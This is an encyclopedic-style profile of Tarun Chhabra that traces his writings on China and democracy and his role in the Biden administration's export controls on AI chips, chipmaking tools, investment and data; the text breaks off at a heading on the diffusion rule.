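# Tarun Chhabra: China, AI and Export Controls, from the Biden White House to Anthropic

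## Before 2021: His career and his case for making democracy central to China policy

Tarun Chhabra is an American lawyer and foreign policy specialist. He coordinated technology and national security policy on President Joe Biden's National Security Council (NSC) staff from 2021 to January 2025, and now heads national security policy at Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's witness biography, *Tarun Chhabra, Distinguished Visiting Fellow, Hoover Institution* (2026), lists him as a visiting fellow at the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University. Much of the public interest in him comes from his White House years, when the Commerce Department issued its October 2022 controls on sales of advanced AI chips to China.

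Chhabra grew up in Shreveport, Louisiana, the son of immigrants from India, and studied at Stanford, Oxford and Harvard Law School. After working at the United Nations under Secretary-General Kofi Annan, he wrote speeches for the US secretary of defense from 2013 to 2015. He then spent two years on President Obama's NSC staff as director for strategic planning and director for human rights and national security issues. According to a biography at FPRI, a foreign policy think tank, he had leading roles in work on the protection of civilians and on openness about US counterterrorism operations, and smaller parts in policy on autonomous weapons and signals intelligence. From 2017 he directed the Project on International Order and Strategy at the Brookings Institution in Washington. In 2019 he became a senior fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET),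 though he kept a Brookings fellowship and, according to CSET's *Tarun Chhabra*, helped direct Brookings' work on China's global influence. The fullest list of dates is in *About Tarun Chhabra*, from the Paul & Daisy Soros Fellowships. The Soros programme gave him a fellowship and CSET employed him, so both have ties to him. Short biographies like these are good evidence of which posts he held but weaker evidence of how much he changed in them.

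The same caution applies to the NSC staff generally. The council itself is a meeting of the president with senior cabinet members and advisers. Its staff works in the White House and coordinates foreign, defence and intelligence policy across the departments. It calls the meetings, drafts the options, and pushes the departments towards a common position. A director works on one set of issues, and a senior director heads an office, but neither has the legal power to issue rules. So when the Aspen Security Forum's *Tarun Chhabra* describes him as having "led the development" of export control policy under Biden, this can only mean that he led the process inside the White House.

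The Commerce Department is mainly responsible for export controls, which require a government licence to send listed goods, software or know-how abroad. Many of these rules cover dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses. Advanced chips are a leading example. Developers train a large AI model by repeatedly adjusting billions of numbers inside it, using specialized chips that do the arithmetic in parallel. A laboratory with older chips can run the same calculations, but it needs more chips, electricity and time, so the supply of good chips limits how large a model its researchers can train and how many people can use the result. Few firms can make advanced chips, most of them in Taiwan and South Korea, and those firms buy their chipmaking tools mainly from the United States, the Netherlands and Japan. A step in a supply chain that so few can perform is called a chokepoint,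 because whoever controls it can deny it to others.

### The 2019 brief

*The China challenge, democracy, and U.S. grand strategy*, a Brookings policy brief of February 2019, set out Chhabra's view of China. It is about political values and hardly mentions chips. Grand strategy means a state's overall plan for using its military, economic and political means towards its most important ends. Chhabra begins with the ends, writing that national security is ultimately the defence of a country's political identity and core values. He takes this idea from the US government's Cold War papers, including NSC-68, the 1950 directive that shaped the containment of the Soviet Union. He admits that the United States often betrayed the principle by interfering in elections and tolerating friendly dictators, and that after the Cold War presidents of both parties were ambivalent about democracy abroad. With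 an authoritarian China rising and democracies in trouble at home, he thinks the United States can no longer remain ambivalent.

His boldest claim is that China may threaten democracy more than the Soviet Union did. He grants that the Soviet Union was the greater military threat, although he expects the difference to shrink. He gives four reasons for his claim.

Chhabra argues that Chinese authoritarianism is flexible abroad. Moscow provoked a backlash by demanding loyalty to a doctrine, while Beijing asks foreign governments to respect its interests without requiring them to study "Xi Jinping thought", which makes them less wary. He cites Australia, where he finds it hard to imagine Soviet political interference getting as far as China's did so quickly. He adds that the target countries are weaker than they used to be. At the time, Freedom House, which scores countries on political freedom,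 placed the United States behind 51 of the 86 countries it rated as free.

Technology is another. Dictators have long had to ration what political scientists call coordination goods, such as a free press and an open internet, because opponents use them to organize. He cites an estimate that allowing press freedom and civil liberties cut an autocratic government's chance of lasting another year by 15 to 20 percent. Machine learning and mass surveillance offer dictators a way to avoid this rationing. The Chinese state can combine its technology giants' data with data from its own cameras, use it to predict behaviour, and sell the surveillance equipment to others. Writers of the time had begun to call this digital authoritarianism, the use and export of surveillance and censorship technology to keep authoritarian governments in power.

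In forty years, China had gone from being poorer per head than Bangladesh or Chad to being the world's largest exporter by 2019. Eisenhower's strategists could assume that Soviet power would decay with time. Chhabra lists weaknesses in China's growth and does not quite predict that it will last, but he says planners must prepare in case it does.

The last reason is weaponized interdependence, a term he takes from the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman for using another country's reliance on one's trade, finance or technology to coerce it. When the Norwegian Nobel Committee gave the 2010 peace prize to the dissident Liu Xiaobo, Beijing broke off trade talks, restricted imports of Norwegian salmon and froze diplomatic relations until 2016. The Soviet Union traded too little with the West to have such leverage. Chhabra acknowledges that the United States has it too. In 2018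 the Commerce Department barred American firms from selling to ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications company that relied on Qualcomm chips and Google's Android system. Observers called the order a death sentence, and the department later withdrew it. The brief mentions an export control only here, as an illustration of dependence, and includes none among its remedies.

For these reasons, Chhabra wants the United States to treat the defence of democracy as a possession goal, a term from the scholar Arnold Wolfers. Possession goals concern things a nation holds and values, such as territory, while milieu goals concern the environment in which it operates. Most theorists put the spread of democracy among milieu goals. Making it a possession goal means treating democracy as something the United States already has and could lose, above all among allies in Europe and Asia whose democracy Washington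 had taken for granted. If those governments were captured from within, a hostile power could come to control the industrial centres of Eurasia without a war. This stretches Wolfers's term, since South Korea's or Germany's institutions are not American possessions in any ordinary sense. But it gives democracy a higher priority, because governments under pressure are much slower to give up possessions than milieu goals.

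Chhabra proposes partial economic separation from China, public investment and stronger alliances. He thinks some "decoupling" is inevitable but full disengagement would be a mistake. Most of his programme is domestic. He calls for spending on infrastructure, research, education and defence, and for an end to the hands-off economics that had governed US policy since about 1980. He also warns against repeating the Chinese Exclusion Act and the McCarthy purges.

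### Intent or effect

In March 2019, Marlowe, McGrath and Preble (2019) discussed the brief on *Net Assessment*, a podcast of the security site War on the Rocks. They used it to debate whether China is a bigger challenge to liberal democracies than the Soviet Union was, and what Americans would be willing to do about it.

The most important opposing case appeared in Foreign Affairs that summer. Jessica Chen Weiss (2019), then at Cornell University, argued in *A World Safe for Autocracy?* that the Chinese Communist Party wants to keep its own rule safe and has not tried to export revolution since Mao. She pointed out that the Chinese system is hard to adopt elsewhere, because its growth depended on a vast internal market, abundant labour and a party apparatus that other rulers cannot copy. Beijing also does not protect every dictator. It voted for UN sanctions on Iran and North Korea, and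 in 2011 it let the intervention in Libya go ahead. On surveillance, she distinguished the spread of a technology from a plan to remake governments. Ecuador installed a Chinese-built camera system from 2011, and a later government opened an investigation into its abuse. She feared that treating the rivalry as a war of ideologies would turn China into the enemy that Washington imagined.

Chhabra had anticipated this in the brief. He wrote that it may be beside the point whether Beijing's support for autocracy is defensive, and that policymakers should worry less about intent than about the cumulative impact of the surveillance it models and sells. He repeated the answer that October in an interview for the Center on National Security's *The Challenge of China* (2019), arguing that loans without conditions and surveillance tools for wavering democracies shift the global balance towards authoritarianism,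 whatever the sellers intend.

This is a fairly good reply to Weiss on the diagnosis, because she agrees with much of it. She accepts that China has made authoritarian rule easier to sustain elsewhere and surveillance cheaper to buy. But Chhabra's argument rests on the effects of China's actions, and in 2019 there was little evidence of those effects. The brief cites a Freedom House finding that Chinese firms were building AI systems to spot threats to "public order" in almost 20 countries, but the number of installations is weak evidence that any government became more repressive or lasted longer as a result. A footnote mentions one statistical study, which linked economic cooperation with China to durability in regimes run by a party and to instability in other autocracies. Chhabra reasonably sets it aside because its data stop in 2008, but he offers no newer study.

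Beijing's intent also matters when choosing a policy. If Beijing mainly wants security, American pressure could provoke the behaviour it is meant to prevent. Chhabra answers that Chinese foreign policy has so far responded more to perceived opportunity than to American provocation. That may well be true, but it is a claim about Beijing's motives, and he relies on it just after telling policymakers to worry less about motives.

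His Brookings colleague Ryan Hass, who had handled China on Obama's NSC staff, attacked the Cold War comparison on different grounds. In *Rethinking US-China Competition* (Chhabra, Doshi and colleagues 2019), a discussion published that June, Hass listed what was missing: proxy wars, a universal ideological struggle and fear of surprise nuclear attack. Chhabra, who spoke before Hass, granted that the differences from the Cold War were enormous. But he said that the Cold War had itself gone through very different phases, and that an authoritarian China armed with AI and entangled with the US economy was in some ways a much greater threat. He also noted that China was already decoupling through its Made in China 2025 plan for high technology, so the United States could only choose how to respond. He favoured an "allied industrial policy", in which friendly governments would build up chosen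 industries and rearrange supply chains together. Mira Rapp-Hooper, another participant, had made a point earlier that is a difficulty for any such plan. She said that even Japan, the closest US ally in Asia, was signing investment deals with Beijing, and that countries in the region would not simply pick a side.

Global China, the Brookings project that Chhabra helped to lead, was partly an attempt to get the missing evidence. It asked specialists on each region and subject what China was doing in their field, and what would follow if it continued and succeeded. The disagreement has continued since the project's launch. *China's Threat to Global Democracy*, an essay in the Journal of Democracy, describes a regime actively working to corrupt and destabilize democracies. Weiss still disagrees. At a Stanford seminar summarized in APARC's *A World Safe for Autocracy*, she said that China makes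 autocracy more viable but that its strategy does not depend on defeating democracy. She and the political scientist Thomas Pepinsky have also looked at Southeast Asia, and they told the Sinica podcast that ideological affinity there does not predict close ties with Beijing. That finding is evidence against an authoritarian bloc, but it is less relevant to Chhabra's narrower point about surveillance, because a government can buy surveillance technology from China without forming close ties with it.

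### Rivalry as an argument for reform

In 2020 Chhabra, Scott Moore and Dominic Tierney expanded the domestic half of the brief into a Foreign Affairs article, "The Left Should Play the China Card". They wrote that progressives disliked talk of great-power rivalry, but that such rivalry had led to many progressive victories. The federal government built the interstate highways partly for defence, and it funded science and schools in response to Soviet advances. In Brown v. Board of Education, the school segregation case, government lawyers told the Supreme Court that racial discrimination gave communists material for propaganda. When there was less rivalry, as in the 1920s and 1990s, taxes fell and inequality grew.

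They thought concern about China could similarly persuade Republicans to support new spending they would otherwise block. Their best recent example was the BUILD Act of 2018, which created a development finance agency with authority to spend up to $60 billion. Conservatives had resisted such an agency for years but changed their minds in response to China's Belt and Road programme of foreign infrastructure lending. They also wanted to double or triple federal research spending and ease the path to citizenship for skilled graduates. They ruled out war as a means of reform and asked progressives to educate the public without inflaming it.

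Some of the history they cite only partly supports their argument. Their most dramatic figures are a federal budget that rose from $6.8 billion in 1938 to $98.3 billion in 1945 and a top income tax rate of 94 percent. Those figures come from a world war, but they recommend stable, managed competition. The early Cold War is a closer parallel, but critics interpret it differently. The Nation's *Why Confrontation With China Threatens the Progressive Agenda* argues that international rivalry raises public spending but sends most of the money to the military, and that hostility to China would block the agreements on labour rights and climate that progressives want.

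Blade-Smith (2026), in *Democrats Have a Chance to Offer a Smarter China Policy*, argues against tying jobs, education and industrial policy to one foreign rival, because doing so turns every domestic debate into a proxy fight about that rival. The reforms then lose independent support, he says, and domestic political needs shape China policy. He adds that years of bipartisan confrontation have left the country as divided as before. He has the stronger case on that last point, since Chhabra and his co-authors had hoped that competition would help mend American politics. But the BUILD Act shows that competition with China can serve the more modest aim of winning votes for a particular bill.

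### Allies, platforms and chokepoints

By the time of the October 2019 interview, Chhabra had joined CSET and was talking about technology in more detail. He said the United States needed to talk to China about the safety and security of AI while competing with it. He warned that controls on chipmaking tools could backfire if the United States acted alone, because manufacturing skill and jobs might move to allied countries, whose firms would then sell to China anyway. He also expected long arguments with allies over export controls, as there had been during the Cold War.

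The third view was that it is better to let China keep using some American technology. His examples were Android and TensorFlow, Google's free software for building machine learning systems. American firms set the standard as long as Chinese developers build on them, and he had noticed that some Chinese data scientists worried about depending on TensorFlow too much. His brief had treated dependence mostly as a danger to democracies, but here he treated China's dependence as an advantage for the United States.

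Both ideas, allied coordination and useful dependence, recur throughout *Agile Alliances* (Imbrie, Fedasiuk and colleagues, 2020), a CSET report published in February of that year on how the United States could work with other democracies on AI. Chhabra was the fourth of five authors, and the report does not identify who wrote which part.

The paper covers countries that had a defence relationship with the United States and a published or planned national AI strategy. The United States, China and Hong Kong were added for comparison, bringing the list to 38. The paper draws on 84 measures, from patents to the number of data centres, and uses between 5 and 15 of them to pick the six best partners for each proposal. Some measures count how often words such as "privacy", "security" and "cooperation" appeared per hundred words in the national AI strategies. This method is crude, as the paper acknowledges.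 India and the United Kingdom scored zero on privacy, though both surely care about it.

They also sent a survey to 60 officials in 27 countries and the European Union in late 2019. Fifteen replied, from 11 countries and the EU. Four in five called the United States a reliable partner on AI, and on average they rated its commitment to responsible use at 7.3 out of 10, against 3.8 for China. The doubters represented the EU, Germany and France. Several officials complained that the US desire to "win" against China hindered cooperation. Because the sample was small and not random, the results are best read as the informed opinions of fifteen officials.

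The ten initiatives fall under three verbs. To "defend", the allies would stop leaks of sensitive technical information, coordinate their screening of foreign investment and exploit hardware chokepoints. To "network", they would share non-sensitive data, invest in machine learning methods that protect privacy, make their military software compatible, fund joint research and train AI specialists together. To "project" influence, they would set international norms for AI and help developing countries build digital infrastructure. The authors also proposed that American, Chinese and European experts meet to agree on what makes an AI system robust, in line with what Chhabra had said about safety talks.

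Initiative 3, on chokepoints, is the part closest to his later work. China was then importing more than $260 billion of semiconductors a year, one and a half times what it spent on foreign oil, and could not manufacture the most advanced kinds. To keep China from making those chips, the initiative called for the United States to agree with the Netherlands and Japan to restrict exports of photolithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon, and with Japan to restrict exports of other chipmaking tools. Without the tools, Chinese firms could not build leading-edge factories and would have to keep buying AI chips from companies based in the United States, Taiwan and South Korea. Those three governments would coordinate the terms of sale.

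The stated goal was to keep China dependent on imported AI chips rather than to deny it the chips. Under dependence, Chinese laboratories still get computing power, but suppliers can cut it off in a crisis. Denial holds the laboratories back at once, but suppliers can then no longer threaten a cutoff, and Chinese buyers have a strong reason to pay for a domestic industry. The initiative is compatible with either policy, since "terms" could be generous or close to a ban. Still, its wording does not call for a ban, and the October 2022 rules went further by restricting the most advanced chips as well as the tools.

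The plan also depended on governments that had not agreed to it. Asked in the survey whether their countries were considering tighter rules on trade in chipmaking tools, about half of the officials did not know, five thought it unlikely, and only the Italian and South Korean respondents called it somewhat likely. Of the six partners that the authors ranked highest for this initiative, only Japan and South Korea had answered the survey. The Netherlands, home of the leading maker of lithography machines, did not reply, and neither did Israel or Singapore. The authors had not surveyed Taiwan.

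## 2021 to 2022: The White House technology office and the first controls on AI chips

In January 2021 Chhabra became senior director for technology and national security on the NSC staff, leading a new office. Jake Sullivan, who ran the staff as Biden's national security adviser, recalled in a 2025 interview, ChinaTalk's *Jake Sullivan*, that he created the office "from whole cloth" because he expected technology to define national security in the years ahead.

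The Carnegie Endowment's *Implementing the Biden Administration’s China Strategy* (2026), a history that draws on interviews with former officials, gives the fullest account of the office's responsibilities. Chhabra's office coordinated policy on technology competition with China, and its staff also held posts in the White House science office. A separate directorate for international economics kept responsibility for sanctions and the screening of foreign investment. Jason Matheny, a former director of CSET, held a more senior White House post that covered technology policy at home and abroad. Few outsiders expected export controls to be the new office's main output. In April 2021 the Institute for China-America Studies predicted that Chhabra would push hard for government spending on technology, as he had in his articles.

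The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes the export rules, decides on licences and enforces both. Commerce also chairs the committee that manages the Entity List, a register of foreign organizations that need special licences to receive American goods. The other members come from the State, Defense and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury, while the NSC staff has no vote. A majority can add a company to the list, but removing one takes a unanimous vote.

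Chhabra explained why the job mattered in a September 2025 ChinaTalk interview, *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*. He said that trade and diplomatic interests always have someone to speak for them in government, so it matters that somebody wakes up every day thinking about the technology contest with China.

### What he inherited from Pottinger

The policy predated the new office. Chhabra credits Matt Pottinger, who handled Asia on President Trump's first NSC staff and later became deputy national security adviser, with starting to fight back in a contest China was already waging. Chhabra singles out the large actions of 2018 and 2019 and says he was privileged to inherit the work of Pottinger's team.

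The Trump administration mostly restricted exports to particular companies, notably the telecommunications company Huawei, and Biden's officials greatly expanded the controls, as *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) recounts. A control on a type of chip applies to every buyer in the targeted country, whereas a control on a named company works only as long as the seller knows who the real buyer is.

Chhabra also thinks the Trump-era measures closed off an option he had favoured in 2019, which was to let China go on using some American technology. By 2025 he was saying that the actions against ZTE and Huawei had made it risky for Beijing to depend on the United States, and he challenged anyone to name a sector in which keeping China "addicted" had worked. According to Carnegie, Pottinger criticized Biden's approach as too weak.

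### A plan that waited a year

Chhabra and several colleagues arrived at the White House already convinced that computing power would determine who led in AI. Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, explains their reasoning in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*. In 2020 researchers had published evidence of scaling laws, which describe how AI models improve regularly as developers use more computation to train them. If the pattern held, whoever controlled the supply of advanced chips would have some control over the pace of AI. Buchanan says the small group that took up the idea in 2021 included Chhabra, Chris McGuire, Saif Khan, Teddy Collins and himself.

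McGuire, Chhabra and the international economics staff then looked for chokepoints in the chip supply chain and legal ways to use them, according to Carnegie. They wanted to move early because they believed a small restriction at that stage would have large effects later. By the summer of 2021, the NSC's cabinet-level committee had approved their strategy paper, and an initial plan for the controls was ready late that year.

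The plan did not take effect until October 2022. The Pentagon and the State and Energy departments sided with the NSC staff. The Treasury objected most loudly. Commerce, which had to write and enforce the rule, was also cautious, as was the US Trade Representative. All of them agreed that some controls were necessary but disagreed about how far to go and how well controls would work.

These accounts are better evidence of Chhabra's role than his biographies. Carnegie calls him a key player on export controls, and Buchanan has firsthand knowledge, although he is also a colleague describing a policy he is proud of. Neither account separates Chhabra's contribution from McGuire's or Khan's. Buchanan is more precise about the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidizes chip manufacturing in the United States. He gives Chhabra and Khan a great deal of credit for it and takes none himself. The broader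 claim that Chhabra led the development of policy on inbound investment and data security rests on his Aspen Security Forum biography. An earlier biography from his time in office, hosted by the Council on Foreign Relations, lists his title and previous posts but does not include that claim.

### "As large of a lead as possible"

Sullivan (2022) made the new aim public on 16 September 2022 in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan at the Special Competitive Studies*. The United States had previously followed what he called a "sliding scale" approach, trying to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors in certain key technologies. He said it now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips.

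Suppose each generation of chips is twice as fast as the last. Under a sliding scale that keeps Chinese buyers two generations behind, they always have chips a quarter as fast as the best. If Washington instead fixes a ceiling at today's best chip and never raises it, those buyers start out level but fall to a quarter of the best speed after two generations and a sixteenth after four, unless Chinese firms learn to make better chips themselves. *Where the Chips Fall*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, interprets the 2022 controls this way, as a means of degrading China's AI capabilities over time.

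Sullivan also drew on the sanctions against Russia after it invaded Ukraine. He said they had forced Russia to use chips from dishwashers in military equipment, and concluded that export controls could gradually weaken an adversary's military as well as deny it technology.

Two weeks later Chhabra defended the change at an online event, recorded in Brookings' *Global China* (2022). He called the goal "absolute advantage" but said it made no sense to restrict a technology that China could copy overnight, or one that a foreign competitor would sell if the American firm could not. Chipmaking tools are very hard to copy, but the United States needed its allies to keep foreign competitors from selling them. Chhabra said he had been on the phone with one ally at 6:30 that morning.

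Chhabra gave his historical defence later, in the 2025 interview. During the Cold War, the United States and its partners restricted exports to the Soviet bloc through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom. Chhabra said that CoCom's members never meant to let the Soviets have technology two generations old. That approach, known as "n minus 2", became popular only after the Soviet Union collapsed, when the United States had no major enemy preparing to fight it. Because he believes China is preparing to fight the United States, he thinks the older practice is the right guide.

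The comparison is good evidence that a fixed lead was chosen for unusually safe years. It is less useful for judging the method of control. CoCom was an agreement among allies, while Commerce described its October 2022 chip control as unilateral and promised to replace it if other countries adopted one together. Denying technology to the Soviet Union also cost Western firms relatively little because, as Chhabra had pointed out in his 2019 brief, the Soviets traded little with the West.

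### The rules of 7 October 2022

The government sent the first restrictions to companies by letter. On 1 September, news emerged that it had blocked Nvidia and AMD, the leading American designers of AI chips, from selling their best products to China. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* describes the weeks of confusion and criticism that followed this partial disclosure. At Brookings, Chhabra explained that a public rule usually follows such letters and said to expect more "relatively soon". The rule came out a week later. CSIS's *A Seismic Shift* calls it the most expansive export control action in decades.

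The full text is in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). It has four main parts.

Exporters now needed a licence to send the most advanced AI chips, or computers containing them, to China, and Commerce would normally refuse it. Factories in Taiwan make most of these chips, so Commerce extended the requirement to foreign-made chips produced with certain American software or technology.

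The control applied only to chips that met two thresholds. A chip's speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved, had to reach 4,800. Covington's *US Imposes Additional Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2022), a law firm's guide, gives the threshold for data exchange with other chips as 600 gigabytes per second, counting traffic in both directions.

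Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for training AI models, met both criteria. It performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and 312 × 16 = 4,992. Its connection to other chips runs at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. By November 2022 Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which has the same computing power but a connection of 400 gigabytes per second. The A800 did not meet the second criterion, so Nvidia could sell it without the new licence. Nvidia could not have avoided the control just by slowing the A100's connection with a software setting, because the control also applied to any chip that a user could program to reach 600 gigabytes per second.

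The connection matters because developers train a large model on thousands of chips at once, and the chips must keep exchanging results. But a slower connection delays only the exchange. If communication takes up a fifth of the training time and none of it overlaps with calculation, cutting the speed from 600 to 400 makes training take about 10 percent longer. That was a serious gap in a policy meant to secure the largest possible lead.

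At Brookings, Chhabra had described this combination of computing power and connection speed as a way to catch only the most advanced chips. Sullivan later admitted that the speed criterion "didn't make sense". Buchanan said that in hindsight he would have used the measure officials adopted in 2023, which relates a chip's performance to its size.

**Supercomputers.** The rule also restricted a wider range of goods when the exporter knew they would go into a Chinese supercomputer. Commerce defined a supercomputer as a system that can reach at least 100 petaflops with 64-bit numbers, or 200 with 32-bit numbers, within 41,600 cubic feet or less. One petaflop is a million billion calculations per second. Commerce also tightened the limits on 28 Chinese organizations already on the Entity List, including supercomputing centres, universities and the AI companies SenseTime and Megvii.

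**Chipmaking tools.** Commerce added certain advanced tools to its control list. It also required a licence for any item under US export law if the exporter knew it would help make chips at an advanced Chinese factory. For logic chips, which do the calculating, the threshold was the generation the industry calls 14 or 16 nanometres. The two main kinds of memory chip had separate thresholds. Commerce would normally refuse these licences too, but it promised to judge applications case by case when the factory's owner had its headquarters in the United States or a listed friendly country. This exception mattered to South Korean and Taiwanese chipmakers with plants in China. Chhabra had said a week earlier that the treatment of multinational firms should be settled in close consultation with allies.

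**Work by US persons.** American citizens, permanent residents and companies already needed a licence to support foreign weapons programmes, but generally only if they knew they were doing so. Commerce argued that this was hard to know in China because of its policy of "military-civil fusion", which aims to remove the barriers between civilian and defence industry. It therefore required US persons to get a licence before helping to develop or produce advanced chips in China, whatever the chips' final use. The requirement applied even to goods outside US export law, so an American engineer needed a licence to service a foreign-made machine in a Chinese factory making advanced chips.

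The controls took effect in stages, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement. The controls on tools applied immediately, those on US persons on 12 October, and those on chips and supercomputers on 21 October. Commerce expected about 1,700 extra licence applications a year, 1,600 of them from the chip controls. Commerce Under Secretary Alan Estevez took public questions on the rules later that month at an event transcribed in CNAS's *A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez* (2022).

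### Weapons, AI and civilian users

Commerce gave military and human rights reasons for the controls. It said China was using advanced computing to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, speed up military decisions and monitor its citizens. The department described AI mainly as a tool for the armed forces and the police.

Chhabra later gave a different emphasis, telling ChinaTalk that a big focus in 2022 had been the development of language models and where it was heading, but that weapons modelling was the easiest thing for people to understand. He added that the weapons argument was true, "but not at the scale that would really be impacted by export controls". Buchanan likewise recalls that officials justified the policy by talking about nuclear weapons and code-breaking. He insists that everything they said was true and that the controls made sense even if one did not believe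 in very powerful AI.

Chhabra gave this account after ChatGPT had made language models famous, but the Brookings transcript shows that it was mostly not hindsight. On 30 September 2022, two months before ChatGPT's release, he publicly listed large language models among the government's concerns about these chips, naming them just before weapons development. He did not tell that audience how little the weapons argument could justify by itself. Some observers immediately suspected a wider purpose. In ChinaTalk's *New Chip Export Controls Explained*, recorded that October, the host Jordan Schneider asked whether the real goal was a long-term economic edge.

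Schneider pressed Chhabra on the same issue in 2025. He guessed that perhaps 1 or 2 percent of the chips would go directly to nuclear modelling or similar work, and said the vast majority would have commercial uses. Chhabra did not dispute the figure, but replied that Chinese technology companies had stopped resisting the security services after Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, disappeared from public view. Those companies already sell cloud computing and cybersecurity to the state, so he sees no reason why they would hold back their AI. He therefore considers some "collateral impact" on civilians unavoidable, and would accept more risk of it if AI could be transformative.

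This answer is coherent, but "collateral" understates the rule's effect on civilians. A limit on chip speed applies to every user. An online shop in Shanghai cannot buy an A100, while a weapons laboratory can run its simulations on older chips below the threshold. The controls can slow China's AI only by reducing the whole country's computing power, most of which is civilian. The argument for them therefore depends much more on the forecast about AI than on the weapons research that officials put first.

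Chhabra's principle could also justify restricting almost any useful technology, since Chinese firms could be made to share it with the state. Sullivan, who set the limit, told ChinaTalk that he wanted a threshold between technology with real security implications and ordinary commercial goods, and that he opposed a total blockade. He also feared Chinese retaliation and had to keep the support of allies, companies and a divided government. Buchanan, who wanted to go further and faster, concedes that someone in Sullivan's position had to weigh concerns that Buchanan could ignore.

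## 2023 to January 2025: Wider controls, allied agreements and AI policy

The October 2022 controls left two large gaps. Dutch and Japanese firms could still sell China chipmaking tools that American firms could not, and Nvidia could still sell China the A800, a version of its A100 chip with a slower connection. Over the next two years the Biden administration worked on both problems. It also restricted American investment in Chinese technology, transfers of personal data to China, and Chinese software in cars. The Commerce, Treasury and Justice departments issued the rules, while Chhabra's office coordinated policy. According to his Aspen Security Forum biography, he also led US diplomacy on these subjects with Japan, South Korea, India, the EU and others.

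### Dutch and Japanese tools

The United States had acted alone in October 2022. *How to Win Friends and Choke China's Chip Supply* (War on the Rocks, 2023) called that a risky gamble and urged officials to align controls with other producers first, especially where foreign firms could most easily replace American ones.

In late January 2023 the Netherlands and Japan agreed to join the U.S. semiconductor export controls. Some officials preferred to call the deal an "understanding", according to CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*. Japan began requiring licences for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment in July 2023. In September the Netherlands did the same for the more advanced deep ultraviolet lithography machines made by the Dutch company ASML. China already could not buy ASML's best machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light. In The Wire China's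 *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China* (2026), Sullivan credits the first Trump administration with that restriction and says Biden's officials built on it.

The Netherlands followed the United States with its own rule, but only after eleven months, and Chinese chipmakers used that time to stock up on chipmaking machines. ASML reported that China's share of its machine sales rose from 8 percent in the first quarter of 2023 to 46 percent in the third.

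### The October 2023 rule and the H20

Commerce took a year to deal with the A800. By then it had concluded that the slightly weaker chips gave Chinese buyers "nearly comparable AI model training capability" (CSIS, 2025). On 17 October 2023 it replaced the test of connection speed with one based on a chip's computing power and size.

Commerce kept the 2022 score, which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers involved. Any data-centre chip that scored 4,800 or more needed a licence, however slow its connection. A chip that scored at least 1,600 also needed one if its "performance density", the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, was at least 5.92. Without this second test, a designer could have split one large chip into several small ones that each scored below 4,800. Commerce also added a lower band for chips that exporters could sell only after notifying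 the government. It covered chips with a score of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a score of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

The A800 has the same score as the A100, 4,992. That is above 4,800, so the rule covered it.

Nvidia then designed the H20 for Chinese customers. It performs 148 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is 148 × 16 = 2,368, just under the 2,400 limit. Its area is about 814 square millimetres, which gives a density of 2.9, below the 3.2 threshold for chips with its score. Nvidia could therefore sell it without a licence or a notification.

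The H20 has only about 15 percent of the computing power of the H100, Nvidia's leading chip at the time. But its memory moves data faster than the H100's, and the speed at which a model generates text often depends more on memory speed than on computing power. The H20 was therefore poor for training large models but good for running them. The 2023 test did not measure memory speed.

Commerce also extended the licence requirement to more countries, including much of the Middle East, and to the foreign branches of companies headquartered in China. In comments collected by CNAS (2023), one expert supported the update but warned that such rules could lead global companies to remove American parts from their supply chains.

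### Investment, data, memory and cars

In August 2023, Biden ordered outbound investment controls, which limit what American investors can put into sensitive technology firms abroad. The Treasury's final rule, which took effect on 2 January 2025, bans some American investments in Chinese chips, quantum computing and AI, and requires investors to report others. Whether an AI investment is banned depends partly on how much computation the developer used to train the system. Chhabra later told ChinaTalk that cyber capabilities had been a focus of the restrictions. Before the order came out, the US chip industry's trade association warned that "overly broad, ambiguous, and at times unilateral restrictions" could make American firms less competitive, Evertiq reported.

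The data controls began with an executive order of 28 February 2024, described in the US-China Business Council's *USCBC Comments on National Security Division*. The Justice Department's final rule bans or limits deals that would give China and five other countries bulk data on Americans. The threshold for "bulk" depends on how sensitive the data is, and is more than 100 people for genetic data and more than 10,000 for health or financial records.

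On 2 December 2024 Commerce restricted high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of fast memory that sit beside an AI processor. China could make its own processors but depended on South Korean and American firms for this memory. The department also restricted 24 more kinds of chipmaking tools and added 140 organizations to the Entity List.

The rule on connected vehicles had a different purpose, which was to keep Chinese technology out of the United States. Modern cars carry cameras, microphones and an internet link, and their makers update the software remotely. In September 2024, Commerce proposed banning Chinese software and hardware from these systems, which China-US Focus' *Focus This Week* (2024) described as an effective ban on Chinese cars. The final rule of January 2025 applies to passenger cars, with the software ban starting in model year 2027 and the hardware ban in 2030. A Chinese trade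 chamber quoted by the state-run Global Times predicted higher costs and slower progress for American carmakers. American companies trading with China were milder, accepting in the US-China Business Council's *USCBC Comments on Securing the ICTS Supply Chain* that the security risks were legitimate.

### The diffusion rule

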